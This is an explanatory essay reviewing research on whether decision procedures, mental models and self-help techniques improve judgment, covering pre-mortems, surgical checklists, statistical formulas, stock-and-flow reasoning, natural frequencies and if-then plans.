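*Long-Term and Lasting Impacts of Personal Initiative Training on Entrepreneurial Success* (Campos, Frese and colleagues, 2025) reports the results after seven years. Firms assigned to initiative training earned $91 a month more than untrained firms, a gain of 52 percent. The effect of conventional training was about a third as large and still not statistically significant. Initiative training raised an index of profits and sales by 0.19 standard deviations, more than twice the Italian and British founders' revenue gain of about 0.08 standard deviations.

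The average combines very different results for men and women, who had gained about equally in the first two years. After seven years, trained men earned $148 a month more than untrained men. Trained women earned $39 a month more than untrained women, a difference that was not statistically significant. Men had invested much more in equipment and vehicles. Women may have worked in trades with less room to grow, or spent the extra money on their families, but the researchers lacked the data to tell.

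Michael Frese, a psychologist who has studied personal initiative since the 1990s, co-wrote both Togo papers, so this trial isn't fully independent either. But the researchers named profits and sales as main outcomes in advance, and reached 83 percent of the owners after seven years. They estimate that the extra profits total more than $6,900 per firm, nine times the cost of the course. That estimate assumes the gains continued from late 2016 to early 2021, when nobody measured them.

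## Do procedures used while deciding work better than lessons learned beforehand?

Researchers have rarely compared the two directly, so the answer is uncertain. Fixed formulas have the strongest evidence of any procedure, and they usually predict at least as well as experts do. Results for other procedures are mixed, and writing down the reasons for a preference can make judgments worse.

A procedure has an advantage over a lesson because people can be prompted to use it as they decide. Most students who had memorised the story of the general and the fortress didn't apply it to the tumour problem until they got a hint. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* distinguishes between training, which changes a person who then has to carry the change into a new situation, and a new strategy, which applies directly to the judgment at hand.

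If the coffee shop's till won't accept a new price until the owner types in how the rival will probably respond, the owner doesn't have to remember second-order thinking. The advantage comes more from being prompted than from the question itself, because an owner who keeps the same question on a card in a drawer has to remember the card, which is no easier than remembering the lesson. Organisations can build a procedure into a form or a meeting, but somebody deciding alone whether to accept a job usually has nothing to prompt them to use one.

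### Asking why the first answer might be wrong

One of the simplest procedures is to consider the opposite. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) gave students with strong views on capital punishment studies of whether it deters murder. They asked some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to check whether they would have given the same study the same rating if its results had favoured the other side. In a second experiment, people chose how to test an impression of someone's personality. In both experiments, considering the opposite reduced bias more than the request to be fair did, probably because it gave people something specific to do.

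Considering the opposite also sometimes reduces anchoring. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked people in the car trade to value a used car after hearing somebody else's figure. Those who first listed arguments against the figure were less influenced by it. The effects in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* were weaker. Among people who had seen a high earlier score for a supplier, those who considered the opposite gave it a lower rating for cost (d = −0.33) and were less likely to want to use it again (68 percent against 74). Their ratings of its service hardly differed. The differences in cost rating and willingness to reuse the supplier were significant only on a one-sided test, which is more lenient than the usual standard.

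People who consider the opposite may improve just by choosing an answer between two possibilities. This helps when their first answer was too extreme, but it makes a correct first answer worse.

The procedure can also help people find things out. In a well-known puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, people learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule, and propose other sets of three to discover it. Many assume that the rule is "even numbers going up in twos" and propose only sets like 8, 10, 12. These also fit the real rule, which is any three numbers in ascending order, so they don't expose the mistake. Trying odd numbers or a descending set soon gives an informative answer. *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task* reports that people solved the puzzle significantly more often when they had learned to use opposites.

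### Imagining that the plan has failed

The psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem for teams about to start a project. After going over the plan, the leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly. Each person privately writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, then they take turns reading out one reason at a time. Afterwards the project manager looks for ways to strengthen the plan. In one of Klein's examples, a team member who had kept quiet until then pointed out that a program for planning air campaigns would run too slowly on laptops in the field. The team fixed the problem with a shortcut the developers already had.

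In research by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), people gave about 30 percent more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had already happened. *The premortem*, on the Jason Collins blog, points out that the research did not assess how good those reasons were, so the extra reasons may not have been correct. Klein's article in Harvard Business Review (2007) misreported the result, saying that the exercise "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", and articles about the pre-mortem often repeat his figure.

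Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the pre-mortem by having 178 students assess a university's plan for a swine flu outbreak, each using one of several methods. Confidence in the plan fell about twice as much after a pre-mortem as after listing pros and cons or listing only cons. It also recovered the most once students had thought of solutions. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students considering a response to a computer security breach. But lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. Neither plan was carried out, so nobody knows which students' confidence was more accurate.

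Other trials have come closer to measuring whether plans improve. Gallop and colleagues (2016) asked teams of experienced programme managers and engineers to identify the risks of adding a new fuse to a torpedo. Experts judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. Teams that held a pre-mortem found more risks that were both original and plausible than teams that brainstormed. They were also better at spotting problems that planners had missed in the real project behind the exercise. However, the 101 participants worked in teams of four to six, so the comparison involved only about 20 teams.

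Peabody (2017), in *Improving Planning*, measured the performance of 52 army cadets, who worked in teams on six timed field exercises. They used a pre-mortem for half the exercises and the standard military method for the rest. With the pre-mortem, teams committed fewer fouls and were less inclined to fixate on one approach, and they took no longer. The pre-mortem's advantage over simply imagining the worst case was less consistent, as it produced more reasons for failure in one later experiment but not in another.

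*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), the largest test, was less favourable. In four studies, 2,345 participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing were less confident, especially compared with people who imagined succeeding. But they blamed their imagined failures more on things they couldn't control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. The participants worked alone, and planning couldn't change the basketball results, so the studies provide little evidence about teams whose members are keeping doubts to themselves.

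### Ticking boxes in the operating theatre

Surgical checklists rely less than most procedures on someone noticing when to use them, because a member of staff reads the items aloud at set points in every operation. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items. Before the anaesthetic, the team confirms the patient's identity and the planned operation. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, and the team checks whether the patient has had antibiotics. Before the patient leaves the operating room, a nurse confirms that no sponges or instruments are missing.

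Haynes and colleagues (2009) compared about 3,700 patients before the checklist's introduction with about 4,000 afterwards, in eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the share of patients with complications fell from 11 to 7 percent. Improvements this large are somewhat hard to explain, because even with the checklist, teams carried out all six tracked safety steps for only 57 percent of patients, up from 34 percent. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements at the hospitals, or the presence of observers, could account for part of the change.

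Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before each hospital began using a checklist routinely with a similar number in the three months after. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and complications barely changed. The results are compatible with anything from a 20 percent fall in the odds of death to a 3 percent rise. That range rules out the near-halving of deaths that Haynes and colleagues reported, at least in a rich health system with an already low death rate, but not a smaller benefit that would still be useful.

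The studies also differed in how hospitals adopted the checklist. The first eight hospitals had volunteered, and local teams introduced it with the researchers' help. In Ontario, the provincial government made hospitals report publicly how often they used it. They reported using it in nearly every operation, but a team can tick every box without having the conversation the box is supposed to prompt. Haugen and colleagues (2015) provide stronger evidence that checklists can help. They randomised the order in which surgical departments at two Norwegian hospitals adopted the checklist, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent.

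A checklist mostly reminds experts to do things they already know they should do, such as making sure no sponge is left in a surgical patient. The success of such checklists is only modest evidence that a list of questions would improve decisions about business strategy, where the difficulty is knowing the answers.

### Better informed, but healthier?

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that sets out the options for a treatment or test, gives the chances of each result and helps patients work out what matters to them. For the man with the painful heart condition, it might show how many patients die from the bypass operation and how the others fare, then help him decide how much risk he would accept to be free of pain.

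The 2024 Cochrane review, led by Dawn Stacey, covers 209 randomised trials with more than 107,000 participants. People who used a decision aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than people who received usual care. They were also nearly twice as likely to have an accurate idea of the risks, and more likely to choose an option that matched their informed values. Some advantage on the knowledge tests was to be expected, because they generally covered facts that were in the aid. But patients need those facts to choose, so this result is more useful than a high score on a test about biases.

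The review doesn't show that decision aids make people healthier, and for many of these decisions we shouldn't expect them to. If two treatments lead to equally long lives but have different side effects, patients may choose better without living longer. Decision quality depends on how well the choice matches the patient's values. That match is harder to measure than survival, and researchers who define it differently may reach different conclusions about the same aid.

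### A table of evidence

Richards Heuer of the CIA developed the best-known of the procedures for intelligence analysts, the analysis of competing hypotheses, to counter confirmation bias. The analyst draws a table with a column for each explanation and a row for each piece of evidence, then marks whether each piece is consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. The analyst favours the explanation with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it.

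Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) gave 50 intelligence analysts a problem whose correct answer was a known set of probabilities, and randomly assigned them either to use the analysis of competing hypotheses or to work as they liked. Analysts who had just learned the method skipped some of its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgments less consistent and less accurate. In a related paper, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) report that the untrained analysts were slightly more accurate. They also adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly and then averaged them across analysts, which reduced the average error by 61 percent.

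A weakness of the method is that marks in a table can hide how strong each piece of evidence is. Suppose the coffee shop's sales have fallen, and the owner suspects either the rival's new discount or a bad batch of beans. Three regular customers say the coffee tastes fine, which is weak evidence against bad beans. The sales records show that the fall began a week before the discount, which almost rules out the discount as the cause. An owner who simply counts the marks will still blame the discount, because there are three marks against bad beans and only one against the discount.

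Police investigators have tried similar methods, also with mixed results. Lenz, Zohrevand and colleagues (2026), in *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, gave 293 current and future German police officers the facts of a real Dutch murder case in which a court had convicted an innocent man. Everyone then saw new evidence that he could hardly have reached the park in time to commit the murder. Some officers had to list how this evidence contradicted their earlier view of the case, and others how it supported that view. The task made no difference to how guilty they thought he was. Officers who looked for contradictions did propose more next steps that could prove them wrong, which might matter in a real investigation because those steps affect what evidence police find.

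The experiment may not have had much bias to remove. In a small pilot, people who saw only the initial facts rated the suspect's guilt at 51 out of 100 on average and an unknown person's at 41, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lenz and colleagues note that the same problem affected several earlier studies. They also describe an experiment by O'Brien in which asking people to find evidence against their own theory reduced confirmation bias, but asking them for other theories did not.

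### Formulas against impressions

The procedures so far leave the final judgment to a person, but a fixed rule can combine the information instead. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed some 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions about their patients with those of statistical formulas, and found that the formulas did better. *On ignoring scientific evidence* (Hogarth, 2006) traces the dispute that followed over the next half-century. In 2000, Grove and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons from medicine, mental health, education and training. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average, though in many studies the two were about equal, and in a few the experts did better. Experienced judges did no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones.

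A simple formula can predict well. Standard statistical methods find the weights that best fit past data. In 1974 Dawes and Corrigan instead chose the weights at random, making sure only that each factor counted in the right direction. On four sets of data, these formulas predicted better than people who had the same information. Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn then showed mathematically that equal weights often work about as well as the best-fitting weights, and sometimes better on new cases. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns that won't recur.

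The owner could use this to hire a manager by scoring each applicant from 0 to 10 for experience, references and a trial shift:

score = experience + references + trial shift

An applicant who is better on all three wins whatever the weights, so the weights matter only when each applicant is better on at least one. If the separate ratings are consistent, the owner will also give equally good applicants the same score on a busy Monday and a quiet Friday.

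Experts are still needed to supply the ratings that a formula combines. In 1972 Einhorn had doctors rate several signs of disease on biopsy slides from cancer patients and estimate how severe the disease was overall. A formula that combined their ratings of the signs predicted patients' survival time better than their overall estimates did.

Averaging predictions is the simplest rule, and people underrate it. Suppose the owner predicts that a price cut will sell 300 extra bags, a friend predicts 500, and the true figure is 420. Their predictions are off by 120 and 80 bags, but the average, 400, is off by only 20. If the friend had predicted 360, both predictions would have been too low, by 120 and 60, and the average would have been off by 90. The error of the average is never larger than the average of the two errors, and it is smaller when one prediction is too high and the other too low.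 Averaging can also improve one person's estimates. When Herzog and Hertwig had people make a second estimate from a different perspective, the average of the two was significantly more accurate than the first.

### Why effective rules are unpopular

Meehl's conclusions outraged clinicians, who found it degrading to defer to a formula. The psychologist Robert Holt, Meehl's most persistent critic, objected that the comparisons were unfair because researchers had checked and refined the formulas on earlier cases but had not given clinicians the same chance. His complaint was reasonable for some of the early studies, but the results held up in later ones.

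Hogarth also tells of a director of admissions who spent much of each year reading applications to a large academic programme. A faculty committee proposed using a formula to admit the top 10 percent and reject the bottom 10 percent, leaving the director to judge the rest. The director disliked the idea, partly because he could no longer say that he read every file himself. Doctors also seem to want people to see that they consider all the information, even when some of it is useless.

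Banks have been much more willing than clinicians to use formulas, and many now decide who gets credit with one that has only a few factors. Clinicians may never find out that a prediction was wrong, but banks lose money on their mistakes, which Hogarth thinks is why they use formulas.

Popular books of mental models make readers feel wiser. Formulas have good evidence behind them, but they make their users feel less important. They suit decisions that people make many times with similar information, such as hiring, lending and diagnosis. For a one-off decision, such as whether a shop owner should sell the shop and move to Portugal, there is no past data on which to base a formula.

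### Students who explained their taste in jam

Writing down one's reasons may make judgments worse, though most advice on decisions assumes it does no harm. Wilson and Schooler (1991) tested this with five strawberry jams that experts at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked from very good to very poor. Students tasted and rated all five, and half wrote down why they liked or disliked each one before rating them. The ratings of students who gave no reasons agreed fairly well with the experts' (an average correlation of 0.55), while the ratings of those who gave reasons barely agreed with them (0.11).

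Wilson and Schooler think people write down whatever reasons are easy to put into words, such as how chunky the jam is, and then adjust their liking to fit. In a second experiment, students chose which psychology courses to take. Some analysed their reasons, and others considered how every piece of information about each course affected their preferences. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Considering every piece of information resembles the careful listing of pros and cons that many decision frameworks recommend.

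Students who disagree with experts about jam aren't necessarily making a mistake, because they may have different tastes. Wilson and colleagues (1993) later let students choose a poster to take home, and those who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied with it a few weeks afterwards. This result is harder to dismiss because the standard was the students' own liking.

This harm is consistent with the results for formulas, because a good formula uses factors known to predict the outcome, while the students used whatever came to mind. The students' task also differs from considering the opposite, in which people look for reasons against a belief about the facts. The danger of writing things down seems greatest when people have a sound feeling they can't easily explain, as they may about food or art, and smaller for decisions such as choosing a mortgage.

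### The missing comparison

Fasolo, Heard and Scopelliti (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias to Improve Organizational Decisions*, reviewed 100 experiments published between 1986 and 2022. Of these, 32 tried to reduce bias in people's thinking, 62 changed how a choice was set up, and six did both. None compared the two approaches. The reviewers also count a prompt to consider the opposite as training, so their categories don't exactly match the distinction between lessons learned beforehand and procedures used while deciding.

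Comparing results across the two groups of studies would be misleading, because more than a third of the experiments that changed the set-up took place in the field, compared with five of the 32 that tried to improve people's thinking. The two approaches also suit different problems. In one experiment, recruiters showed less gender bias when they assessed several candidates side by side instead of one at a time, and nobody had to know in advance who was best. But many changes to the set-up, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out, require somebody to know the better choice already, and nobody can know that for the owner's price cut.

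A later experiment comes closer to the missing comparison. In *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, Siebert and Siebert (2023) had people read a study suggesting that firefighters who take risks are better at their job, then told them the study was invented. Many people still believed its claim to some extent, and the researchers analysed the 251 who did. The table shows their average opinions on a scale where 4 means taking risks makes no difference and 7 means it helps as much as possible.

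| What people did after learning the study was invented | Opinion at the start | Just after the retraction | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filled in an unrelated questionnaire | 4.06 | 5.27 | 5.25 |
| Read a short lesson on this bias | 3.97 | 5.32 | 4.73 |
| Wrote at least three arguments for the opposite view | 4.01 | 5.33 | 4.78 |
| Read three arguments for the opposite view | 3.99 | 5.40 | 3.87 |

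The lesson (d = 0.44) and the writing procedure (d = 0.43) worked equally well, each removing about a third of the lingering bias. Reading ready-made arguments worked far better (d = 1.36), but this may have been ordinary persuasion, and someone has to supply good arguments.

The equal result doesn't show that lessons and procedures are equally useful in everyday life. People read the lesson immediately before giving their final opinion, and it reminded them that the study was invented and shouldn't influence them. They didn't have to remember the lesson over time or notice that it applied, so it was working as a procedure. To compare the two fairly, researchers would need to test people without warning weeks after the lesson.

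Some decisions leave no time for a procedure. A police officer whose suspect starts running can't stop to fill in a table, so the Chicago course drilled its five steps until officers could use them from memory. Most procedures also need some teaching. The torpedo teams practised their method before they began, and the intelligence analysts, who had only recently learned theirs, left out steps.

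## Which popular mental models have been tested at all?

Researchers have tested some popular mental models, such as sunk cost and base rates, fairly directly. The nearest evidence on second-order thinking is about a narrower skill, working out how things build up over time, and well-educated people are surprisingly bad at it.

The trials described so far tested single ideas, procedures or purpose-built courses. None tested whether people who read a whole book or list of mental models later made better decisions than people who hadn't. Results for single ideas can't show this, because someone who has read a list of 100 models also has to pick the right one. In the tumour experiment, most students failed to do that with just three stories until they got a hint.

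### Looking past the first conclusion

Farnam Street blames a lack of second-order thinking on "first conclusion bias", the tendency to stop at the first idea that seems to solve the problem. Its essay illustrates this with hypothetical companies and cites no experiments. If the explanation is right, people should do much better once something makes them think again.

The closest tests of this are experiments in system dynamics, the study of how things change through accumulation, delay and feedback. A stock is a quantity that builds up or runs down, such as the water in a bath, and flows are what fill or drain it. Many delayed consequences involve stocks and flows. For example, a firm that halves its losses may expect its debts to start falling, but they keep rising, more slowly, until the losses stop.

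In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) tested students at MIT's business school, more than half of whom had studied engineering, computing, mathematics or science. In the easiest task, students had to draw the amount of water in a bath over time. The bath starts with 100 litres. For four seconds, 75 litres a second flow in and 50 flow out, so the bath gains 25 litres a second and reaches 200. The inflow then drops to 25 litres a second, and four seconds later the bath is back at 100. Students earned 77 percent of the marks on average.

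When the inflow rose and fell gradually, students averaged 48 percent. Fewer than half showed the level rising whenever more water entered than left. One student, who had a doctorate in physics, wrote the correct equations in the margin and then drew a curve unrelated to the right answer.

Another task is more like second-order thinking, because one consequence leads to the next. A factory makes and sells 10,000 widgets a week and has a target stock of 50,000. Orders suddenly rise to 11,000 a week, but production takes four weeks to respond, so stock falls to 46,000. Raising production to 11,000 would only stop the fall. To replace the missing 4,000, the factory has to make more than it sells, for example 12,000 a week for four weeks. Only 44 percent of students drew production rising above orders, and 11 percent drew a rise of the right size.

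In *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008) gave 173 graduate students an even simpler problem, with no delays. The students saw a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute. About 95 percent could say when the most people entered and when the most left, but only 44 percent could say when the store was fullest, and 31 percent when it was emptiest.

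A store keeps filling as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest when the graph's lines for people entering and leaving cross. The most common mistake was to choose the minute when the crowd was growing fastest. Shortening the graph from 30 minutes to 12 did not significantly help, and neither did replacing it with a table or a written description. Changing the store to a bathtub did not significantly help either, although only 13 people got that version.

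Cronin and colleagues also tested whether people would correct their mistakes if made to think again. They told 32 undergraduates that they could leave once all their answers were right, or else after an hour. After each attempt, the students learned which answers were wrong. Five correctly answered the question about the fullest minute on their first try. Of the other 27, four got it right on their second try, and six still had it wrong when the hour ended. All 27 knew that their first answer was wrong and had a good reason to look for another, so stopping too early can't be the only reason for the errors.

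Many people don't seem to understand accumulation. In another experiment, 37 students had to write down how many people were in a store after each of five minutes, if it started empty and ten people entered and five left every minute. Nearly half got this wrong, mostly by answering five every time instead of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. Asking "And then what?" seems unlikely to help them, since the task had in effect already asked them that for each minute.

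These problems cover only part of second-order thinking, because they involve no rivals or customers. A shop owner who can't read the graphs may still know that the shop across the road will match a price cut. But the results are a good reason to doubt that a prompt is enough when consequences build up over time.

### What a course in system dynamics changed

Teaching people about stocks and flows seems to help, at least in the short run. In *Does formal system dynamics training improve people's understanding of accumulation?*, Sterman (2009) studied a half-semester MIT course that included two full sessions, readings and an assignment on the topic. A week after the assignment was due, 167 students took an unannounced test in which they had to draw the number of people in a store from a graph of people entering and leaving. A quarter got it wrong, compared with 46 percent of students who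 had done the same task on the first day of the course a year earlier.

The improvement was largest on problems of medium difficulty, where flows changed at a steady rate and errors fell from 46 to 15 percent. On the hardest problems, errors fell from 64 to 41 percent. The share of students who copied the shape of a flow when drawing the stock fell from 33 to 13 percent.

Sterman could not assign students to the course at random, but the classes from the two years were very similar in age, work experience and education. The more serious limitation is that students took the test in the classroom where they had just studied the subject. Sterman notes that nobody knows how long the skill lasts, or whether students would use it without a cue to think about stocks and flows.

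Earlier results were mixed. According to Sterman's summary, Pala and Vennix (2005) found that students who took a system dynamics course improved more on the department store problem than students who took a research methods course. But students did significantly worse on the factory problem after a semester of system dynamics than before it. That counts against any general improvement in second-order thinking, because the factory problem is the one that requires people to follow a delayed response through to its consequences.

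### Counting people instead of multiplying percentages

A base rate is how common something is before we consider the evidence about a particular case. Bayes' rule is the formula for combining a base rate with new evidence. Suppose 1 percent of people have a disease, and a test detects 80 percent of those who have it but also wrongly flags 10 percent of those who don't. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone with a positive result has the disease is:

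(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 0.075

The same answer follows from natural frequencies, which are counts of people. Of 1,000 people, ten have the disease, and eight of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 also test positive. So eight of the 107 positive results are correct, or about 7.5 percent. A frequency tree is a diagram of these counts, with 1,000 people at the top splitting into 10 and 990, and each branch splitting again by test result. It shows that the answer is so low because there are so many healthy people that their false positives far outnumber the true positives.

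In 2001 Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer compared two computerised lessons, one that taught people to put probabilities into Bayes' rule and one that taught them to convert probabilities into natural frequencies using a tree or a grid. All the test problems gave probabilities, so people who had learned the second method had to convert them themselves.

*Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* reports that correct answers rose from 10 to 90 percent among people taught to use natural frequencies and from 0 to about 65 percent among those taught Bayes' formula. Five weeks later, the natural frequency group still got 90 percent right, while the formula group had dropped to about 20 percent. Gigerenzer writes in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* that there was no sign of the usual forgetting even after three months.

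When the researchers offered a reward for correct answers, people who had learned the formula stayed at about 70 percent instead of declining, according to *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*. Some of them had practised to earn the bonus.

Later trials found much less retention. *Explaining computation of predictive values* compared frequency trees with two-by-two tables, which sort people by whether they are ill and how they tested. During training, 59 percent of the tree group solved at least four of five problems. Of those who returned for the follow-up, only 26 percent solved that many, and 72 percent solved one or none. The table group did about as badly.

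In *Natural frequency tree- versus conditional probability formula-based training for medical students' estimation*, accuracy also rose after training and then fell nearly to its original level within a month. The students took the last test remotely and unsupervised, so some may have made less effort.

In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio taught 113 students to use either the formula, tables, grids or trees. All four groups did equally well at first, but the formula group solved fewer problems four weeks later. Students therefore probably retain the method of counting people longer than a memorised formula. The 90 percent in the 2001 study looks more like a best case than a typical result.

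Practice may explain part of the improvement in some of these studies. In *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026) gave 256 people problems already written in natural frequencies. Some received a short lesson. Others only worked through more problems and, as the title indicates, improved about as much.

Presenting a problem differently can also help as much as teaching people to solve it. In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, 36 percent of students solved a problem stated in probabilities, and 68 percent solved one stated in natural frequencies. After an hour's training, 64 percent solved a problem stated in probabilities. A hospital that rewrites its leaflets could help its patients about as much as an hour's class would, without requiring them to learn or remember anything. The class is more useful to people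 who have to interpret figures that nobody has rewritten.

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the numbers. Outside a classroom, people first have to realise that a base rate matters and then find one, as the trained forecasters did when they looked for a reference class.

### Eight models and their nearest tests

The table pairs eight popular models with the closest tests among the studies described so far. Inversion means approaching a problem backwards, for example by asking what would make a plan fail. A circle of competence is the set of subjects a person knows well enough to judge, and the advice is to stay inside it. A margin of safety is room for error, such as spare time before a deadline.

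| Model | Closest test | Result | Distance from real decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order thinking | Drawing how a stock responds to changing flows or orders | Many educated people failed; after a course, errors on one kind of problem fell by nearly half | Far: graphs with no rivals or customers |
| Sunk cost | Written questions after a semester's class or a three-hour session | Large gain after the class; no detectable effect four weeks after the session | Medium: the questions describe everyday choices, but nobody has to make one |
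| Opportunity cost | Written questions after the same class; reports of behaviour after a brief lesson | Large gain after the class; the lesson also changed what people said they did | Medium: no independent record of their choices |
| Base rates | Estimating the chance of disease after a positive test | Large gain at first; later results ranged from 90 percent correct to almost no lasting gain | Medium: the problems are realistic but supply all the numbers |
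| Law of large numbers | Phone survey about sport during a statistics course | Statistical explanations of a hot start to the season rose from 50 to 70 percent | Medium: an unannounced test, but with no decision to make |
| Inversion | Pre-mortems | Teams found more risks; people working alone were no more likely to act | Fairly near: some teams worked on realistic plans and field exercises |
| Circle of competence | Calibration training | Beginners became less overconfident about classifying blood cells | Far: being less sure is different from declining to decide |
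| Margin of safety | None that is close | Unknown | No test to judge |

The models tested most directly tend to be those with a right answer that a teacher can mark. A question about sunk costs, for example, is easy to write and score. The right margin of safety depends on how likely an error is, how much damage it would do and what the extra room costs, which makes the model harder to test but not less useful. A trial could teach margin of safety to half of a group of project managers, then check whether they allow more time and money for problems, and whether the delays they avoid justify the extra time and money.

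### Can a non-practitioner pass on an expert's skill?

Some critics think the whole genre is a mistake. In *The Mental Model Fallacy*, on his blog Commoncog, Cedric Chin argues that people who want to improve at a skill should not read descriptions of mental models by writers who don't practise that skill.

Chin accepts that successful people have better mental models, but thinks the most valuable ones are tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to put into words. A writer who has never run a business lacks the experience to understand what a successful owner is trying to describe, so readers get a poor account of it.

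Chin gives an example from the tennis coach Timothy Gallwey, who showed a beginner ten forehands without explaining them. The beginner copied the stroke almost perfectly but didn't move his feet, although footwork was the one thing he had noticed and mentioned. Chin also imagines Warren Buffett and Charlie Munger writing down every model they know. He expects they would still invest better than someone who had studied the list for a year.

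They probably would, but the list could help its readers a great deal and still leave them far behind Munger.

On Commoncog's forum, a reader objected that Munger himself recommended checklists, and quoted several passages as evidence. Chin replied that these only show what Munger said he did, and that experts are poor at describing their own thinking. When Munger explained how he designed a student dormitory, Chin heard him reason by analogy with ships, whose designers face similar problems, rather than go through a list. Chin had also tried for seven or eight years to follow Munger's recommendations and mostly failed.

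The jam experiment gives some support to the idea that people describe their own thinking badly. But Munger's advice could be good even if he never used a checklist himself. Surgical departments in Norway had fewer complications after adopting a checklist, and that result doesn't depend on how the best surgeons think. Chin's failure is also weak evidence, since it is only one person's experience.

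There is better support for the claim that practice matters, from the debiasing game and the Chicago police course, although neither study isolated the effect of practice. But experience alone is not always enough. People found the bathtub version of the store problem no easier, even though baths are familiar, and experienced clinicians did no better than inexperienced ones when compared with formulas.

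Some useful knowledge can be written down. A frequency tree, for example, fits on half a page, and people can learn to use it from a computer. In his later FAQ for Commoncog, Chin comes closer to this evidence by accepting that frameworks and thinking tools are useful within limits. Farnam Street concedes that some people would do better to become expert in a narrow area and accept mistakes outside it.

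None of these studies tests whether it matters who writes the description. Researchers could ask an experienced shopkeeper and a journalist to each explain how to respond to a rival's price cut, then randomly assign new shop owners to read one explanation, the other, or neither. They could then compare the prices the owners set the next time a rival cuts prices. The group that read neither would show whether reading an explanation helps at all.

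## Does self-improvement advice improve people's lives?

Some self-improvement advice does improve people's lives. Simple planning techniques help people do what they already intended to do, and self-help books can relieve depression. The evidence that broader programmes improve people's lives comes mostly from participants' own reports. When researchers have recorded behaviour instead, the gains have tended to be small.

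### Deciding in advance when to act

An if-then plan links a situation to an action. For example, someone who wants to exercise more might decide that if it is Tuesday and they have just left work, they will go straight to the gym. According to *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions*, thinking about the situation beforehand makes people more likely to notice it, and the link makes the action easier to carry out.

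People who have learned a mental model often fail to notice when it applies. The coffee shop owner could resolve, "If I am about to change a price, I will first write down how the rival will respond." The plan might then remind the owner to use the model, like the hint that most students needed to solve the tumour puzzle.

In 2006 the psychologists Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 studies with more than 8,000 participants and found that if-then plans had a fairly large average effect on whether people reached their goals (d = 0.65). Most comparison groups had also set a goal, so the benefit came from the plan. In a later analysis of 642 tests, average effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 and were larger when people rehearsed the plan and badly wanted to reach the goal.

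The effect in children is towards the lower end of that range. *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children* (Breitwieser and Reinelt, 2026) found an average of g = 0.31 across 42 studies. Strict tests are less common. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) looked for randomised trials on eating fruit and vegetables. It excluded planning without the if-then form and required an active comparison group. Only ten articles qualified, with 2,399 participants in all.

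Studies in this area judge whether people reached a goal from recorded behaviour, such as turning up at a clinic, or from people's own accounts, such as how much fruit they say they ate. Milkman, Beshears and colleagues (2011) used clinic records. They sent a company's employees reminders about free flu vaccinations at work, and 33.1 percent of those who got the ordinary reminder were vaccinated. The rate was 4.2 percentage points higher among those whose reminder also invited them to write down a date and time, which is roughly a d of only 0.1. But nobody checked whether the employees wrote anything down, and the invitation cost almost nothing.

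In mental contrasting, people imagine reaching their goal and then imagine the main obstacle, before making an if-then plan for dealing with it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) combined 24 results from 15,907 people and found an average effect of g = 0.34. The effect was larger when an experimenter guided people through the exercise (0.47) than when they worked from a document (0.28), which is closer to what the reader of a book does. The true effects may be smaller, because the meta-analysis also found signs of publication bias.

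Both techniques help people pursue goals they have already chosen, but not choose better ones. For example, a business owner who has decided on an unwise price cut may just be more likely to carry it out with a good if-then plan.

### Books for depression and books for success

The best evidence for self-help books concerns depression. *Self-help interventions for depressive disorders and depressive symptoms*, a 2008 review, describes a meta-analysis of 17 trials, mostly of people with mild to moderate depression. Those who worked through a self-help book or similar material improved much more than those still waiting for treatment (d = 0.77). Six trials of *Feeling Good*, David Burns's guide to cognitive therapy, found a larger difference over four weeks (1.36), but the trials were small and of limited quality.

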